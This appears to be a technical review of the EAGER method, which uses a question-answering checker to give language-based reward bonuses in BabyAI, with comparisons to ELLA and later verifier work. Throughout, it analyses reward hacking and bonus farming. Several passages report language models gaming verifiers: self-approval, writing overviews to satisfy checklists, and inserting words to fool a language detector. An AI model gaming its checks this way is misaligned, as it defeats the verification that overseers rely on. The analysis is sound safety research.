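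In EAGER, the instruction takes the place of the document and the trajectory takes the place of the summary. EAGER uses only half of the original method, because it generates no questions from the trajectory. If an agent moves other objects around before putting the red ball beside the blue box, it loses time and may lower the checker's confidence, but no question tests whether the instruction called for those extra actions.

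QuestEval and EAGER also score answers differently. For questions about the document, QuestEval gives credit based on how likely the question is to be answerable from the summary, whether or not the answer is correct. Scialom and colleagues chose this because a correct answer can take many forms, such as "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics". They accept that a summary can then get credit for a wrong answer. EAGER can require the correct answer because its answers are single words from a short list. Under QuestEval's rule, an agent that left the red ball beside a green box could get a bonus for the wrong answer "green".

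The idea of a special output for questions that the text cannot answer also comes from QuestEval. Scialom and colleagues trained their model to use it partly by pairing questions with random paragraphs. Without these pairs, the average correlation fell only from 0.331 to 0.324 in the version that weights all questions equally. The pairs may matter more for an agent in training, because it will repeat whatever earns a bonus, whereas the summaries weren't written to exploit the metric.

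### The option of giving no answer

EAGER calls this output "no_answer". Carta and colleagues illustrate its purpose with the instruction to pick up the red box and then the red ball, in a room where the only box is red. A checker that must always name a word could infer the box's colour from the room and answer "red" before the agent has moved. The agent would get a bonus unrelated to its behaviour, and because the question would then be closed, it would get nothing for picking up the box.

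The checker can also guess correctly without any clues. A random guess is right one time in six for colour and one time in three for object type. Wrong answers carry no penalty for the agent, and in the one-room task the checker has up to 128 steps to guess the right word.

The checker can output "no_answer" until the agent's behaviour fits the question. Carta and colleagues argue that this prevents reward hacking. They train the checker on successful trajectories, so it learns to connect the words of an instruction with the behaviour that fulfils it. They also train it to output "no_answer" when a trajectory and a question don't match. If an agent then completes the sub-objectives one by one without a meaningful trajectory, the checker should output "no_answer" and the agent should get no bonus. This is a prediction about how a trained network will generalise, and unlike the limit on λ,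 it has no proof.

To test for guessing, the researchers inspected a hundred trajectories in which the wording or the contents of the room gave the answer away. They found no case where the checker guessed correctly at the start. This is encouraging, but with only a hundred trajectories the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the inspection did not cover guesses made later in the episode.

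Another of their measurements covers later guesses. In the task of putting one object next to another, they counted how many different attempts the checker needed to find the right word, starting from its first answer other than "no_answer". The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the average for guessing the possible words in random order without repeats.

| Hidden word | Checker's average attempts | Random order |
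|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object to move | 4.37 | 3.5 |
| Type of the object to move | 2.55 | 2 |
| Colour of the target object | 1.69 | 3.5 |
| Type of the target object | 1.25 | 2 |

The checker did much better than random guessing at identifying the target object, but no better at identifying the object to move. Carta and colleagues explain that the trajectory is still short and incomplete when the checker starts trying to identify the object to move, and they see no sign that this hurt the agent's learning. But the checker can try a question again after a wrong answer, so the agent may have earned some of these bonuses only because the checker went through the options until one was right.

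### One instruction, three trajectories

Suppose a room contains a red ball, a blue box and a green key, and the instruction is to put the red ball next to the blue box. In each of three trajectories, the agent picks up the red ball at step 10. What it does next differs:

- **Task done properly:** it carries the ball to the blue box by step 20 and puts it down beside the box at step 22.
- **Objects touched separately:** it drops the ball where it found it, walks to the blue box, picks the box up and drops it again.
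- **Wrong object:** it carries the ball to the green key and leaves it there.

The table shows what the agent would earn with λ = 2.4, EAGER's published value for this task. The confidences are invented for illustration.

| Hidden word | Task done properly | Objects touched separately | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | "red", 0.6 → 1.44 | "red", 0.6 → 1.44 | "red", 0.6 → 1.44 |
| ball | "ball", 0.7 → 1.68 | "ball", 0.7 → 1.68 | "ball", 0.7 → 1.68 |
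| blue | "blue", 0.8 → 1.92 | no_answer → 0 | no_answer → 0 |
| box | "box", 0.9 → 2.16 | no_answer → 0 | no_answer → 0 |
| Total bonus | 7.20 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Task reward | 16.9 | 0 | 0 |

Neutralisation cancels the successful agent's bonuses, leaving a discounted return of about 13.6. The two failures keep their 3.12 in bonuses, worth about 2.8 after discounting, so only a very slow success would have a lower return.

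The checker withholds the last two bonuses because the agent never brings the ball to the box. If the key were blue instead of green, the checker might fill in "put the red ball next to the blue ___" with "key". That answer is reasonable given the trajectory, but it isn't the hidden word, so the agent would still get no bonus.

The first two bonuses are harder to withhold. The three trajectories can be identical up to step 10, in which case the checker receives identical inputs and must give identical answers. Those inputs don't show that the agent is about to drop the ball. "No_answer" can therefore stop bonuses only after a meaningless trajectory has diverged from a meaningful one. The agent keeps any bonus it earned before then, even if it fails.

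A stricter checker could answer nothing until the ball is beside the box. Both failures would then earn zero, as Carta and colleagues describe. But the successful agent would get its bonuses only when it completed the task, and neutralisation would then cancel them. An agent that had never succeeded would get no guidance. A hand-written condition that the ball must end up beside the box has the same problem.

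EAGER is useful only if the checker answers somewhat early, and the method doesn't set how early. That depends on how the network generalises from complete trajectories to partial ones. Early answers can also let an agent collect the bonus without finishing the task. With the confidences in the table, an agent that carried the ball to the blue box and never put it down would collect all 7.20.

### ELLA's two classifiers

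ELLA splits the decision between two networks that each take much less input. The termination classifier takes a single observation and a short instruction, such as "go to the red ball", and predicts whether the agent has just completed it. Mirchandani and colleagues trained it on 15,000 episodes by a scripted expert for each family of short instructions. They used the last observation of each episode as a positive example and a random one from the same episode as a negative example. They also paired final observations with instructions that did not match. The classifier reached 99% accuracy. Cutting the data to 2,000 examples made no difference to the agent, but with 100 examples the accuracy was only 66% and the bonuses became too noisy to be useful.

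The relevance classifier compares the text of the short instruction with the text of the full one, without using any observations, and predicts whether completing the short one helps with the full one. It starts by treating every short instruction as relevant. Each time the agent completes the full task, ELLA records which short instructions it completed along the way and keeps only those that also appear in the agent's earlier successes at the same task. In Mirchandani and colleagues' example of the red ball and blue box, early successes might include visits to unrelated objects, but after more successes only "go to the red ball" might remain.

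At that point, the agent would earn exactly one bonus in each of the three trajectories above, because it always goes to the red ball. Early in training, when everything still counts as relevant, it would also earn one for visiting the green key. None of the short instructions for this task covers whether the agent was carrying the ball when it reached the box. ELLA therefore relies on its cap, its limit on λ and neutralisation to keep meaningless trajectories from becoming attractive.

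An advantage of ELLA's narrower judgements is that a designer can measure the termination classifier's accuracy directly, because there is a definite answer to whether the agent has reached the red ball. It is less clear whether the word "red" already applies to half a trajectory.

### Partial credit

Both methods reward an agent for completing only part of a task. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* that this is a general weakness of rewards based on matching behaviour to language. Many such rewards come from a similarity score or a classifier with a smooth output, so a near miss gets a smaller reward instead of none. Even a simple instruction like "cut down the tree" combines an action with an object, and an agent can get one right without the other. Huang and colleagues analyse actor-critic learning, a common family of algorithms, and find that such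 rewards weaken the pull towards policies that reach the goal and add a pull towards those that don't.

Huang and colleagues tested their own reward model in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. It helped a basic learning algorithm that could not otherwise solve the rooms, but agents with language rewards learned more slowly than agents that explored well without them. They conclude that earlier successes were largely due to weak baselines. They did not test EAGER, whose "no_answer" option allows a reward of exactly zero for a near miss. In the example above, though, the agent still gets a reward of 3.12 for half the instruction.

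Developers now train language models with a similar scheme, in which a model turns the user's request into a checklist and a verifier checks whether the response satisfies each item. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses the fraction of satisfied items as the reward. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these conditions earns 2/3. Training with this reward raised scores on an instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points.

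They also work out when a checklist gives a better training signal than a single verdict on the whole response. Averaging over several items reduces noise, but partial credit rewards failures. For a failed response, their condition guarantees an improvement if

(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

K is the number of items, and Δ is the share of them that the failed response meets. The verifier correctly rejects an unmet item with probability q′, and α′ is 1 for a verifier that never errs. On the right, 1 − q is the false acceptance rate of the single verdict. If a response meets two of four items and the item-by-item verifier never errs, the left side is 0.25 + 0.06, so the guarantee applies only if the single verdict wrongly accepts at least 31% of failures. If the response meets three of the four items, that minimum rises to 63%.

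The risk is greater here than in EAGER because the checklist score replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. *Soft-SVeRL* also shows the value of a fixed checker. When the model being trained verified its own answers without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its test score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps.

A language model can also satisfy a checklist without doing what the user asked. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that in early experiments, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Such an overview can touch on every item in the checklist.

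*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators with about 18 questions per prompt on whether the requested content is present. When the prompt calls for a literal reading, it also uses questions on whether the image contains anything unwanted, which is something like the half of QuestEval that EAGER leaves out. Separate detectors look for known tricks, such as excessive photorealism in an image that should look like a cartoon. A detection cancels any positive reward from a model of human preferences, but avoiding the trick adds no reward, so the generator cannot farm the detectors. "No_answer" likewise can withhold a bonus but never grant one.

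A general language model used as the checker may not decline to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no answer, rest on false premises or leave out necessary details. Training for reasoning made the models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The test used written questions rather than trajectories, but a checker that reasons well and rarely abstains might deduce the colour of the only box in the room when it should decline to answer.

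## Training the checker to refuse meaningless trajectories

Carta and colleagues built the training set for EAGER's checker entirely from successful trajectories, without labelling any by hand. To teach the checker to output "no_answer", they paired some of those trajectories with questions about other goals.

### Collecting successes

BabyAI comes with a scripted bot that can solve all of its tasks. The bot breaks each instruction into steps such as exploring, picking up an object or opening a door, and uses only information that an agent could have found by exploring (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, *BabyAI*, 2018).

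Carta and colleagues ran the bot until it had succeeded 7,500 times at each of four kinds of task: opening a door, picking up an object, putting one object next to another, and carrying out two commands in sequence. Each trajectory comes with its instruction, so masking a word in the instruction produces a question and its correct answer. A single checker trained on all 30,000 trajectories needs fewer examples of each task than a separate checker would, because a sequence such as "put the blue key next to the red box then open the grey door" helps it learn about both putting and opening.

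The checker's examples don't cover everything the agent later has to do. In Unlock-Medium, the agent must fetch a key of the right colour before it can open the door, but the door-opening examples never require a key.

### Adding clumsy successes

The bot is efficient, needing an average of 12.4 steps to put one object next to another in a single room in Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' data. An untrained agent wanders, turns back and picks up the wrong things. A checker that has seen only direct routes may not recognise progress in such a trajectory, so the agent would earn no bonuses early in training, when it most needs them.

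Carta and colleagues therefore made the bot clumsy. At each step, with probability p, they replaced its action with a random turn, step forward, pick-up or drop. They drew a new value of p for each trajectory:

| Probability of a random action (p) | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10% |

A 12-step trajectory contains about one random action at p = 0.1, while at p = 0.8 the bot controls only one action in five. The researchers discarded every failed attempt, so the noisiest trajectories probably make up less of the final set than you would expect from the table.

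They then compared this wide set with a narrow one that had no random actions. Agents learned faster with the checker trained on the wide set in both the put-next and sequence tasks. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't give a number for the size of the effect.

Discarding the failures also removed the examples most like bonus farming. Keeping them is difficult because they have no ready-made labels. If the bot picks up the red ball and then runs out of time, the instruction alone doesn't determine whether the checker should answer "red".

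### Making refusals learnable

A checker trained only on trajectories paired with their own instructions would have no examples where "no_answer" is correct. So for each new trajectory, Carta and colleagues pick one of the last three instructions used. If it differs from the trajectory's own instruction, they mask its words to create questions and label those questions "no_answer".

For example, suppose the agent has put a red box next to a blue ball, and the question is "put the red ___ next to the blue key". The agent did move a red box, but not to a blue key, so the checker has to learn to refuse instead of answering "box".

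The researchers keep only some of these questions, with probability

P(keep) = 0.325 / (1 + exp(6.75 − 3n)) + 0.095

where n is the number of words the two instructions have in common. With no shared words, the exponential is about 854, so the fraction is almost zero and the probability is about 10%. With two shared words, the exponential is 2.1 and the probability is 0.104 + 0.095, or about 20%. With three, it rises to 39%, and with four to 42%.

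The paper doesn't specify which words n counts. Any two put-next instructions share "put", "the", "next" and "to", so n must count only the colours and objects for the formula to pick out near misses. That reading also fits the researchers' stated aim of having about as many "no_answer" questions as questions for any other answer. If colours and object types are random, the formula keeps about one "no_answer" question for every two put-next trajectories, while each colour is the correct answer about once in every three trajectories and each object type about twice in every three.

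Near misses are useful because the checker can't reject them with a shortcut. If a question mentions a grey key and the agent never went near one, the checker can refuse regardless of what the agent did with the red box. When only the last word differs, the checker has to work out where the box ended up. By the same estimate, pairs of instructions that share three descriptive words make up about 4% of random pairs but 13% of the refusals the formula keeps.

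*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for robots by pairing successful actions with wrong instructions. It chooses wrong instructions within a limited range of similarity to the correct ones, because very different instructions make the task too easy, while nearly identical ones may be impossible to tell apart and can make training unstable.

EAGER's formula has no such upper limit, and its procedure can produce contradictory labels. Suppose the true instruction is to put the red box next to the blue ball, and the mismatched one is to put it next to the blue key. Masking "key" gives "put the red box next to the blue ___", which is also one of the true instruction's questions. The same trajectory and question then get both "ball" and "no_answer" as labels. Carta and colleagues don't discuss this problem. By the estimate above, it would affect about 3% of put-next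 refusals, but half of the refusals that pair two door-opening instructions, because these differ only in colour. A designer can avoid it by dropping any mismatched question that also belongs to the true instruction.

Another option is to use the agent's own behaviour as negative examples. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trains a reward model alongside the agent, using examples of completed instructions as positives and the situations the agent reaches as negatives. As the agent improves, more of these "negatives" are really successes. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the model must then rely on irrelevant differences between the expert and the agent. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results by discarding the 75% of negatives that the reward model scored highest.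 EAGER avoids this problem by training its checker before the agent starts, but its checker never learns from the agent's actual failures.

### Failures the set leaves out

Every refusal in EAGER's set pairs a question with a trajectory that completed some other goal. The set therefore contains no examples of an agent that:

- carries the red ball to the blue box but never puts it down
- picks up the ball, drops it and visits the box separately
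- moves the ball next to the box and then takes it away again
- wanders past the right objects until time runs out

The checker may still refuse in these cases, but only by generalising from different ones. An agent looking for bonuses is likely to produce trajectories like these.

Later work on robots adds some of these failures artificially. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to score a video of a robot from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They create failures from successful videos by changing the instruction, as EAGER does, or by cutting the video short. They also include real robot attempts scored by people. The table shows the model's average error in points, with and without the artificial failures.

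| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on real attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training with changed instructions alone left a substantial error, and adding shortened videos reduced it. But the benchmark includes artificial failures made in the same way, so training on such examples naturally helps. On the real attempts, the artificial failures made almost no difference, perhaps because all three models had also trained on real failures of that kind, whereas EAGER's checker has none to learn from.

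Shortened videos don't show an agent undoing its progress. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward model trained only on successes may give high rewards to failures. To create examples of failure, they play part of a successful video backwards. A video of a robot grasping a cup, followed by the same frames in reverse, looks like a robot dropping the cup. The model learns to predict progress that rises until the reversal and then falls.

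Both methods use graded scores, which can give partial credit to an unfinished attempt. In EAGER, labelling every shortened trajectory "no_answer" would remove the early bonuses that guide the agent. Reversed trajectories would be safer to add because the agent undoes its progress in them. Training on them could help the checker withhold later bonuses, but EAGER cannot take back a bonus during the episode.

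### Testing new goals and unfinished trajectories

To test generalisation, Carta and colleagues trained a checker on the sequence task with some goals held out. It answered 67% of questions correctly for unseen goals, compared with 74% for goals it had seen. The small drop suggests that the checker learned more than a list of instructions. But the new goals were probably mostly new combinations of familiar colours, objects and commands, so the test is weak evidence of how the checker would handle unfamiliar words.

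A single success rate also combines two errors. The checker can refuse a genuine success, which deprives the agent of some guidance, or approve a meaningless trajectory, which gives the agent a bonus for farming. A checker that is right 67% of the time could be making mostly either error. Measuring the false acceptance rate, the share of meaningless trajectories the checker approves, requires a separate set of such trajectories.

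Unfinished trajectories are another test, because the checker trains only on complete ones but has to judge the agent at every step. The attempt counts for the put-next task showed that it needs more guesses early in a trajectory, but not whether it started answering too early or too late. A designer could find out by cutting held-out trajectories at several points and recording the checker's answer to each question at each point.

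### How many examples a checker needs

Carta and colleagues did not test how far they could reduce the 7,500 trajectories per task. The closest evidence is from ELLA's termination classifier, which Mirchandani and colleagues tested on a task that involved opening a door and picking up an object. Training the classifier on 2,000 examples was enough, but the agent performed worse with 500. With 100, which was too few, the classifier was 66% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

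These numbers may not carry over to EAGER, because ELLA's classifier has an easier job. It classifies a single observation, and its training set includes examples of unfinished attempts and 35 wrong instructions for each final observation. The single-room version of the task has only 36 "go to" instructions, so those 35 would be all the wrong ones.

### Why the same data did not teach a policy

Carta and colleagues tested whether the checker's training data, which included thousands of successful trajectories, could train the agent directly. An agent trained to copy the trajectories moved around the relevant objects in the put-next task but never completed a goal. Implicit Q-learning, a method that learns from recorded trajectories without further practice, scored zero on the same task and 6% on a simpler one that only required going to an object.

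This is consistent with earlier results. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that imitation needs between 244,600 and 322,700 demonstrations to reach 99% success on the one-room put-next task, more than 30 times the number EAGER's checker used for the same task.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the checker's advantage. The checker was far less than 99% accurate, and some of the actions in its training data were deliberately random, so they are poor examples to imitate. The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the network's architecture. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised imitation success on BabyAI's hardest level from 77% to 90.4% with three minor changes to the agent's architecture. EAGER also has to train its agent through reinforcement learning, so it needs fewer demonstrations than imitation but far more practice.

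Still, recognising success should take less data than learning to achieve it. A policy has to choose well at every step, and a mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, making further mistakes more likely. If each action were right 95% of the time and any error meant failure, the agent would complete a 12-step task 54% of the time and a 90-step task only 1% of the time. Real agents can recover from many errors, but longer tasks still give them more chances to go wrong. The checker may wrongly withhold or grant a bonus, but its mistakes don't change what happens next in the episode.

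Bahdanau and colleagues add that knowing what an instruction requires should carry over to new conditions better than knowing how to carry it out. They tested this in a grid world by making all red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%, although almost all of them were still possible. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to retrain the policy, which raised success to 69.3%. The reward model was therefore still useful in the new conditions, although retraining recovered less than half of the lost performance. Nor could the reward model always be trained well with few examples. In another experiment, 8,000 examples of completed goals gave a success rate of 60%, and the best performance took more than 100,000.

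More recently, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier to score how well a robot's proposed actions fit an instruction, then used it to choose among several proposals (*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, 2026). On a simulated benchmark, this beat further training of the policy on the same data by 22% in familiar conditions and 13% in unfamiliar ones. But this was an easier test than the one EAGER's checker faces, because the verifier only chose among actions from a policy that had not trained against it, while EAGER's agent trains on the bonuses.

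## What the experiments show about the checker

Carta and colleagues tested EAGER on four BabyAI tasks and found that agents mostly learned faster with it than with other bonuses or with none. They also write that pretraining the checker on successes "prevents reward hacking", but their experiments measured learning speed and did not count how often agents farmed bonuses.

### Four tasks in a grid world

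Every agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Carta and colleagues compared EAGER with ELLA, RIDE and plain PPO, which receives only the task reward. They trained each method with four random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices, so each learning curve averages four runs. Tasks labelled "Local" take place in one room and those labelled "Medium" in two.

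| Task | What the agent must do | How EAGER compared |
|---|---|---|
| PutNextTo-Local | put one object next to another | better than ELLA and RIDE |
| PutNextTo-Medium | the same, across two rooms | better than ELLA and RIDE |
| Unlock-Medium | find the matching key and open a locked door | better than ELLA, slightly better than RIDE |
| Sequence-Medium | carry out two commands in the right order | behind ELLA early on, ahead by the end; better than RIDE |

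These methods start with different information. RIDE and plain PPO use no demonstrations, and Carta and colleagues say it is unsurprising that EAGER beat RIDE, because EAGER's checker had learned from example trajectories. ELLA is a closer match because it also has pretrained knowledge of the tasks. But it rewards different sub-objectives, so EAGER's lead could come from better sub-objectives and have little to do with rejecting meaningless trajectories.

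On Sequence-Medium, ELLA was ahead for the first 150 million frames (steps of experience). Carta and colleagues attribute this to EAGER's checker answering "no_answer" too often while the agent's trajectories were still noisy. EAGER then overtook ELLA, and from 350 to 650 million frames the two were about level. Both succeeded mostly at instructions without a "put next" command, which make up half of the total. After that, EAGER pulled ahead on the other half. The researchers suggest that its checker recognised progress on these harder instructions, while ELLA first had to learn from its own successes which short instructions were relevant.

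### A gap of two steps

The paper gives final scores only for Unlock-Medium. The last column below is calculated from BabyAI's reward for finishing this task at step t, not taken from the paper. That reward is 1 − 0.9t/128 before the scaling used in training.

| Method | Final average reward | Standard deviation | Steps per episode if every episode succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER | 0.8903 | 0.011 | 15.6 |
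| ELLA | 0.8765 | 0.0006 | 17.6 |
| RIDE | 0.8761 | 0.0002 | 17.6 |
| Plain PPO | 0.8747 | 0.0021 | 17.8 |

A success earns at most 1 on this scale, so even plain PPO must have been completing at least 87% of its episodes. All four methods had learned to find the key, which was the difficult part. EAGER's final advantage over ELLA is equivalent to finishing each episode about two steps sooner, or to succeeding in about 1.5 percentage points more episodes at the same speed. Carta and colleagues say that EAGER was still improving while the others were stuck in a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves), so the gap might have grown with more training.

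They tested the difference between EAGER and ELLA with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, and report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹. This is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were really equally good. Four runs per method cannot produce such a number from these scores. If the standard deviations describe the spread across runs, then

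t = (0.8903 − 0.8765) / √(0.011²/4 + 0.0006²/4) ≈ 2.5

and the p-value is about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ with the same averages and spreads would take about 145 independent values per method.

The researchers probably counted many episodes, or many points on the curves, from the same four runs. Such a test can show that these four EAGER agents outperformed these four ELLA agents, but it is weak evidence about a fifth run, because all the episodes from one run share a single trained policy. If the true gap and spread match the reported ones, eight runs per method would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. EAGER's lead in several different tasks is better evidence for the method than this p-value.

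### Taking the method apart

Carta and colleagues also removed parts of EAGER one at a time in the put-next task. They report the results as learning curves, without final scores.

The agent learned more slowly without the "no_answer" option. It may have been farming the bonus by repeating whatever made the checker guess correctly. But lucky guesses would also add random noise to the reward, which slows learning even if the agent never exploits them. Each lucky guess also closes a question before it has guided the agent, which could slow learning too. We can't tell from the learning curves which of these explanations is right.

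In another version, the agent received the full λ for any correct answer, regardless of the checker's confidence. This also slowed learning, but it made the bonuses larger as well as independent of confidence. An answer with a probability of 0.3, for example, now earned more than three times as much as before. To isolate the effect of confidence, the researchers would have had to reduce the fixed bonus until both versions gave the same average amount.

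Other researchers have had good results with yes-or-no bonuses granted only when the model's confidence is high. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to visit several objects in order in a BabyAI-style task, using bonuses from models that measure how similar the agent's behaviour is to an instruction. With one such model, the agent scored 12.4, compared with 24.9 without a bonus. Granting a single fixed bonus above a high similarity threshold raised the score to 31.2. With a second model, which takes account of changes over the trajectory, the same method raised the score from 19.4 to 29.7. Part of the gain may come from ending repeated bonuses, which EAGER never allowed.

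*VLAW* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics. A reward model that answered yes or no reported success too often, and counting a "yes" only when its probability was above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 hand-labelled trajectories. EAGER's yes-or-no version had no such threshold, so a barely preferred answer earned the full bonus. Carta and colleagues did not try a threshold, which would remove the reward for doubtful answers, whereas scaling by confidence only shrinks it.

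The most informative ablation about farming removed neutralisation, the step that takes the bonuses back after a success. In the one-room task, the agent then learned faster at first but ended up in a local optimum, because the bonuses distorted its final policy even with the checker running and the cap in place. The paper does not describe the resulting behaviour. The agent might have taken unnecessary detours on the way to success, or collected bonuses without succeeding.

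### How accurate the checker has to be

To find out how much the checker's quality matters, Carta and colleagues saved copies of it at different stages of its pretraining and trained agents in the one-room put-next task with each copy. The learning curves were similar for all copies with a success rate above 0.56 on test questions. The researchers also fitted a smooth curve relating the success rate to the average task reward over the whole of training, and it was almost flat above a success rate of 0.52.

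These thresholds are stricter than they look, because picking at random among the eleven possible answers would be right only about 9% of the time. Both thresholds also come from experiments in one small room, where an agent can find the goal fairly easily on its own.

The weaker checkers spread their probability over more words and often picked the right word by luck, so they granted more bonuses than the better checkers at the start of the agent's training. Their success rate rose further as the agent trained. Carta and colleagues explain that the bonuses drew the agent towards paths on which the checker answered correctly. Once the agent learned to reach the goal, the success rate fell back to its pretraining level.

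This is the closest the paper comes to observing bonus farming. It supports the idea behind "no_answer", because the better checkers refused more often and their agents learned faster. But the agents with weak checkers also recovered, and their checkers cannot have corrected them. The task reward probably did, helped by neutralisation. In a task where the agent rarely reaches the goal, that correction would come later or not at all.

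Refusing too many bonuses also hurts agents, as the slow start in Sequence-Medium shows, but it seems to do less harm than granting false ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues built an artificial reward model that recognised every sub-objective perfectly, then damaged it in two ways. One version ignored a certain percentage of the sub-objectives. The other recognised all of them but also gave a small one-time bonus of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false bonuses hurt the agents more. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a map has many more locations than sub-objectives, so the same percentage produces many more false bonuses than missed ones.

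*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every answer a language model wrote in English, so at first the model earned almost nothing for correct answers. Training was delayed but did not collapse. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while another inserted repetitive words that misled the language detector. The paper notes that if a verifier rejects everything in some area, training there can at best plateau. A checker that rejects most noisy trajectories is therefore tolerable as long as the agent sometimes produces one the checker accepts.

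### The evidence on farming

Carta and colleagues also inspected a hundred trajectories and found no lucky answers at the start of an episode. This rules out frequent rewards for doing nothing, but it does not rule out farming by an agent that has had millions of steps to learn which behaviour the checker accepts.

Maps also show where trained agents walked in five randomly chosen rooms. Agents trained with EAGER took more compact paths than those trained with ELLA and returned to the same squares less often. An agent that farmed rewards by wandering between objects would not usually move this way. But the maps cover only five layouts and show agents after training, when neutralisation has had time to remove the incentive for detours.

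The rules that EAGER adopted from ELLA could account for much of the good behaviour. Mirchandani and colleagues introduced the cap specifically to prevent reward hacking. ELLA has no equivalent of "no_answer" and still learned most of its tasks faster than plain PPO.

EAGER's checker also could not replace the cap. It processes the whole trajectory so far, so once it can answer a question correctly, it can usually answer it again at the next step. Without the cap, an agent could pick up the red ball, stand still and collect the same bonus until time ran out.

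The evidence indicates that the checker makes learning faster and probably makes farming less attractive, but no measurement shows that it prevents farming. At the published values of λ, an agent that collects every bonus and then fails can earn more than one that succeeds slowly. The other rules leave this incentive in place, and only the checker can remove it. The improvement from "no_answer" suggests that the checker removes some of it.

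### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication or direct rebuttal of EAGER's experiments. Some later papers mention EAGER only in passing. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it as one of several works that use BabyAI, and *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) lists it among its references.

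Carta and colleagues had planned to train the checker while the agent was learning and to move to realistic environments with instructions written by people. Carta's next paper, *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), instead uses a text version of BabyAI, and its reward is zero until the agent completes the task.

*CAREL* (Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues, 2024), a later BabyAI method, also tracks which parts of an instruction the agent has fulfilled, but gives no bonus that the agent could farm. It splits the instruction into sub-tasks and compares each one with the agent's observations. When the similarity jumps well above its running average, it hides that sub-task from the policy so that the agent concentrates on what remains. Because the comparison is unreliable early in training, the method hides a detected sub-task only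 with a low probability at first, rising to about 76% by the end. A false detection can still hide part of the task the agent has yet to do. The paper compares CAREL with two other methods, but not with EAGER.

The most relevant criticism comes from Huang and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that language-based bonuses look good mainly against weak baselines. This applies less to EAGER, because it outperformed RIDE, which is an exploration bonus. But stronger exploration bonuses exist, and nobody has compared EAGER with one of them, a newer novelty bonus called DEIR. In the object-visiting task of the 2024 paper, DEIR raised the score from plain PPO's 24.9 to 55.5, higher than any language bonus achieved without DEIR.

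The 2023 paper also separates the effect of partial credit from the effect of a checker's mistakes. It replaces the trained reward model with exact rules that compare the agent's behaviour with a list of correct trajectories. It tests each rule in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with ten seeds, on agents that also receive a curiosity bonus. The learning score below is higher when an agent wins earlier and more often during training.

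| Language bonus | Learning score | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exact rule: complete matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exact rule: half the bonus for partial matches, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exact rule: partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Rewarding only complete matches made no significant difference, but partial credit seriously hurt performance, even though the rule was always right about what the agent had done. When bonuses could be earned in any order, one agent kept trying to earn the bonus for the last instruction, which was to walk left to the door, without first getting the key that opens it. EAGER also gives partial credit, and its sub-objectives have no order. However, it also uses neutralisation and a checker that takes the rest of the instruction into account, so the effect may not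 be the same size.

### A test that would isolate the checker

An experiment on EAGER could combine exact rules of this kind with a direct count of farmed bonuses. BabyAI is well suited to this because its simulator tracks where every object is and its scripted bot can finish a task from awkward situations. The number of steps the bot would still need therefore measures progress independently of the checker.

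A bonus would count as farmed if the episode fails and the bot would need at least as many steps to finish from the end of the episode as from the point where the agent received the bonus. This covers an agent that picks up the red ball and drops it somewhere useless, and one that carries it to the blue box but never puts it down. A bonus would not count as farmed if the agent was still getting closer when time ran out. Agents will sometimes fail in the same way by accident, so the researchers should also apply the count to agents trained without bonuses, recording the bonuses the checker would have granted them.

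They would then train agents with four different checkers:

- EAGER's published checker
- the same checker without "no_answer"
- a simple detector that grants a bonus whenever the agent touches an object named in the instruction
- an exact rule that uses the simulator's information to grant a bonus only for picking up the right object and then bringing it to the right place

All four checkers should grant the same average bonus to successful trajectories, so that none has an advantage just from giving larger bonuses. Each would run under two sets of rules, one with neutralisation and the strict λ limit of 0.14 for the one-room task, and one without neutralisation and with the published λ of 2.4. The cap has to stay on in both, since without it any of the first three checkers might reward an agent for standing still. With eight seeds per combination, there would be 64 training runs.

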